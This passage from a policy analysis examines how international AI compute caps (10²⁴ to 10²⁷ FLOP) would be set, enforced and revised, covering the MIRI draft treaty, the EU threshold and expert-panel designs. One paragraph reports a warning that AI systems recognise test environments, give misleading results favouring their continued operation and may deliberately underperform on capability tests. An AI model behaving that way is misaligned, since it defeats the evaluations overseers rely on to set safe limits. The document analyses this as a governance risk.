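Unlike the EU's law, this one sets a timetable, but the department can only advise. Only lawmakers can change the number, by passing an amendment, and they have no duty to respond to the advice. If they do nothing, the threshold stays at 10²⁶, just as the EU's stays at 10²⁵.

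### Treaty proposals from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷

Proposals for an international cap disagree with one another much more than the two existing laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four focus on verification and specify no cap. The others include the MIRI draft treaty, the proposal for a Compute Pause Button, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

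| Proposal | Training cap (FLOP) | Supervision starts at (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²², monitoring | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, licence | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, licence | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

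The caps differ by a factor of 1,000. If efficiency rose threefold a year, it would take more than six years for a cap of 10²⁴ to allow what a cap of 10²⁷ would allow today.

The EU requires testing and reporting at 10²⁵, two proposals would start licensing there, and another would impose a complete ban. A threshold that is familiar to governments can therefore require something very different from them. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, but a figure that is reasonable for extra scrutiny may not be reasonable for a ban.

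The MIRI cap would prohibit new training runs at a scale companies have already reached. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10²⁴. They chose a lower figure because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms and want to leave some room for algorithms to improve. They call the numbers in their draft best guesses that need more study.

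Limits on computing speed can matter as much as the cap on total compute. Aguirre's proposal and that of Miotti and colleagues both set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster running at Aguirre's maximum speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would reach it in about 116 days. At Miotti and colleagues' maximum of 10¹⁹, it would take more than three years, and few developers would wait that long. A panel that reviewed only the cap would therefore miss the more important limit.

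A body that sets a cap also needs to know whether inspectors could detect a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as a threshold falls. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (a measure of computing power based on NVIDIA's H100 chip) by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

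The H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips run at half that speed, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days, while even a site with 10,000 would need more than six years to pass 10²⁷. A cap of 10²⁷ is therefore much easier to enforce from the air, though a panel might consider it far too high to be safe.

Koopmanschap and Barten took the 10,000-chip detection limit from a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a government that hides its chips may be able to conceal a larger one. The MIRI draft tries to solve the detection problem by bringing almost every cluster above 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because searching for smaller clusters would be increasingly impractical, so the limit depends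 on what inspectors can do as well as on what is dangerous.

### Changing the cap in the MIRI draft

The draft gives the power to change thresholds to two bodies. An Executive Council sets policy and initially consists of the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body does the technical work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. A change would go through these steps:

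1. The technical body proposes a new threshold through the Director-General. It would learn about algorithmic progress partly by monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and testing the resulting models.
2. In ordinary cases, any member of the Council can veto the proposal.
3. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can put the new threshold into effect immediately.
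4. An emergency change lasts 30 days.
5. After that, it lapses unless the Council approves it. The Council needs consensus, so either the United States or China can end the change by refusing.

Suppose researchers discover a method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, the saving Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer. The Director-General lowers the cap the same day from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which keeps permitted capability where it was. If China or the United States refuses to approve the change a month later, the cap returns to 10²⁴ FLOP. That is now enough to reach a capability that previously took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

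The emergency power delays a government that wants the higher cap by only a month. That month may still be valuable, because diplomats could negotiate while the lower cap held and inspectors could look for developers already using the new method. The draft's article on the Council does not make clear whether a member can veto an emergency change before the 30 days are up, or whether the Director-General can reissue it when it lapses.

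Another article gives the more cautious country more leverage. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from inspectors representing both the United States and China, who must be physically present at the site, so either side can block a run by withholding approval. If China refused to lower the cap, the threshold would stay unchanged, but American inspectors could stop approving Chinese runs above 10²³. Chinese inspectors could do the same to American runs.

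In practice, each country could therefore impose a cap as low as 10²² on the other, and retaliation would probably extend it to both. This protects against an outdated threshold better than the emergency power does. But developers could learn little from the published number about what they could train, and disputes over other matters could affect decisions on training runs.

The technical body can also propose changes to definitions, which can change how much compute the cap allows without changing the number itself. The draft counts operations either in the format the developer used or as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever total is higher, so a developer cannot lower its total simply by switching number formats. If the Council adopted a looser counting rule, a cap of 10²⁴ would allow a larger run.

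Scher and colleagues defend giving the power to so few countries because any agreement has to include the United States and China, and because fewer members can respond more quickly. The Council can invite other countries to join its debates and can admit new members, but countries outside it have no veto, even though they would also be exposed if a cap failed. Unlike the UN panel's membership, the Council's reflects who has the chips rather than who has a stake in the outcome.

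The draft's precedents include the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A fixed number suited that treaty because a 150-kiloton explosion is as powerful now as it was then, whereas AI developers can do more with each FLOP every year.

The MIRI draft also tries to slow that change by banning research that would make frontier AI training more efficient. If the ban worked, the Council would have to revise the cap less often. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary here because a threefold yearly gain would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and nobody knows whether those could be monitored. Critics who reject the ban therefore need another way to deal with a cap that keeps falling towards the level of home computers.

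### How a panel would choose the new number

These procedures determine who may change the threshold, but not how to work out the new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend convening an expert panel regularly and praise the EU's delegated acts as a way to revise thresholds quickly, but acknowledge that this "doesn't address how an expert panel would choose a new threshold".

They propose lowering the cap when a broad set of capability tests shows that developers need less compute for the same performance.

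Suppose a cap starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and the best model trained with that much compute gets a certain score. Later, somebody reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the panel would cut the cap to a quarter. If it then divided the cap by three as a safety margin because the tests are imprecise, the new cap would be about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The test results would determine the cut to a quarter, but the panel would have to justify the safety margin in some other way.

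This method never checks whether the starting point of 10²⁵ FLOP was right, so that number is still a judgement about an unknown risk. If models trained with that much compute were already dangerous on the first day, the tests would keep permitted models at that level of danger, and if they were harmless, the tests would preserve an unnecessary ban.

Developers would also have an incentive to hide their progress. A company that reached the reference score with unusually little compute would lower the cap for itself as well as its competitors. It could avoid submitting its most efficient model, or overstate the compute it had used. Regulators normally worry that developers will understate their compute to stay below a threshold, so they would need ways to catch both overstatement and understatement.

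The tests may become less reliable too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising test environments and producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. If a model deliberately scored badly, the calibration would miss a gain in efficiency and leave the cap too high. Testing several models in the monitored range would help unless they all did the same.

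Even with honest models, one surprising result should not move a global cap by itself, because earlier estimates of how fast followers catch up varied enormously with the score used as the reference. A panel could wait for several models to confirm an improvement, or average the gains across scores. Either would make the estimate steadier, but waiting would leave the cap too high for longer if the first result was correct. The choice depends on how bad that would be, so calibration again requires a judgment about which errors matter most.

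### Four ways to divide the work

Existing and proposed arrangements, and those in other fields, suggest four ways to divide responsibility for a threshold. They differ most in who weighs the two kinds of error and in what happens when people disagree.

| Arrangement | Who makes the value judgement | What holds on deadlock | What it borrows from the IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate assessors and deciders | Governments, using the assessment | The existing number, or no number | Author teams, review and neutrality |
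| A recommendation that must get an answer | Experts in their proposal, then the decider | Usually the existing number, with a published explanation | Expert review and written replies to comments |
| A chosen risk level and a rule | Governments when they set the goal, and experts when they design the rule | The rule continues to produce numbers | Government scoping and the experts' control of uncertainty estimates |
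| Delegated power with a veto | The delegate, then whoever can block the change | Usually the existing number | Technical advice and, in the MIRI draft, consensus |

#### Separate assessors and deciders

This would be the easiest arrangement to start, because the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report already supply assessments. Governments could ask the panel for regular estimates of efficiency gains, with their uncertainty, and use them in their own negotiations. The panel could keep its current mandate, and a country that disliked the resulting cap would have no reason to attack the scientists.

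If algorithms suddenly became 7.2 times more efficient, the panel could publish a thematic brief within weeks, but the cap would not move until governments agreed. This arrangement works best where the threshold only triggers reporting, since a few months of delay means missing some reports. It suits a cap poorly, because a single run in those months might be the one the cap was supposed to stop.

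This arrangement also makes it easy to hide the value judgement, because busy ministers may just adopt the panel's central estimate. The panel could make this harder by not giving one.

#### A recommendation that must get an answer

In Britain, a minister who rejects the Climate Change Committee's advice on a carbon budget has to give reasons. No AI regulator has a similar duty. California comes closest with its annual recommendations, and its lawmakers could add a deadline for a public reply. The EU could ask its scientific panel for an opinion on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and require the Commission to accept the opinion or explain within a few months why it would not.

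The main benefit of a duty to reply is that the Commission would have to explain a decision to do nothing. It has been able to leave the 10²⁵ threshold in place without saying whether it thinks the figure is right, wants more evidence, or is avoiding a dispute with member states. It might still not choose the best number, but critics could check its reasons against the panel's evidence.

The experts would have to recommend a specific number and, unless lawmakers had stated an aim, choose the aim too. This gives up the IPCC's neutrality, though the expert review and written replies would still help outsiders check the work. After a sudden efficiency gain, the experts could recommend a lower number the next day, and the government could lawfully refuse it. When a cap's stakes are catastrophic, a well-argued refusal may be no better than no response.

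#### A chosen risk level and a rule

A government or treaty conference could choose an acceptable chance that the cap is too high and let experts calculate the cap from that, as in the earlier quantile example. The bluefin tuna rule is the nearest working precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues supply part of such a rule, with tests for when to lower the cap, but they do not say what chance of error governments should accept.

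Under this rule, the threshold could still fall if governments were deadlocked. The next calculation would lower it to reflect the efficiency gain if the tests had detected that gain. As with the falling default described earlier, a government that wanted to stop the cut would have to persuade the others, and a mistaken rule would be just as hard to stop.

The hard part is writing the rule. No government has named an acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe, and ministers would probably be reluctant to announce one. Governments would also have to define the danger precisely enough for experts to estimate its likelihood. "Systemic risk" is too vague, and "a one in 100 chance" sounds more precise than it is when experts cannot agree how to calculate it.

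Governments might be able to give experts a narrower instruction, such as capping general capability at its level when the treaty starts. Experts could estimate capability much better than the chance of a disaster. They would still choose the tests and the safety margin, but governments would have chosen the level and would have to defend it.

The IPCC's scoping process is useful at the start, when governments define the task, as is its practice of letting authors decide their own confidence ratings each time someone runs the calculation. If governments approved the result line by line, they would regain the veto that the rule was meant to remove.

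#### Delegated power with a veto

The EU and the MIRI draft both let an official body act before the usual political process has finished. A new EU threshold takes effect unless a majority in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council objects, but an emergency threshold under the MIRI draft expires after 30 days unless every member of the Executive Council approves it.

The EU's version protects a new threshold much better once the Commission has acted, but it does nothing to make the Commission act. The MIRI version gives the Director-General a stronger reason to act, because the job exists to prevent a dangerous run, but it protects a new threshold for only a month. A treaty could combine the strengths of both by letting an emergency cut to the threshold stand unless both the United States and China rejected it. Neither country would like that, since the other could keep the cut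 in force alone, though the inspectors' approval rule already gives each of them nearly the same power.

In both systems, the delegate makes the first value judgement. The Commission would weigh the burden on European firms against the risk of missing dangerous models, and the Director-General would decide which security risks are serious enough to skip the normal process. Those with a veto can reverse the result without publishing a competing estimate. Requiring them to publish one would build on the IPCC's useful practice of recording dissenting governments' objections.

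Future chips might make some of these defaults hard to evade. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a processor to each AI chip that could be used to make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. They discuss rule updates that expire after a limited time, extensions when governments disagree, and a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

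When the current rules expired, a government that had refused every update would face tighter limits if the baseline contained a low compute cap, and looser ones if the baseline were permissive. The countries that signed the agreement would therefore have to decide in advance whether to risk limits that are too tight or too loose. They would also have to trust the hardware before it could help. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms of this kind need another two to five years of development.
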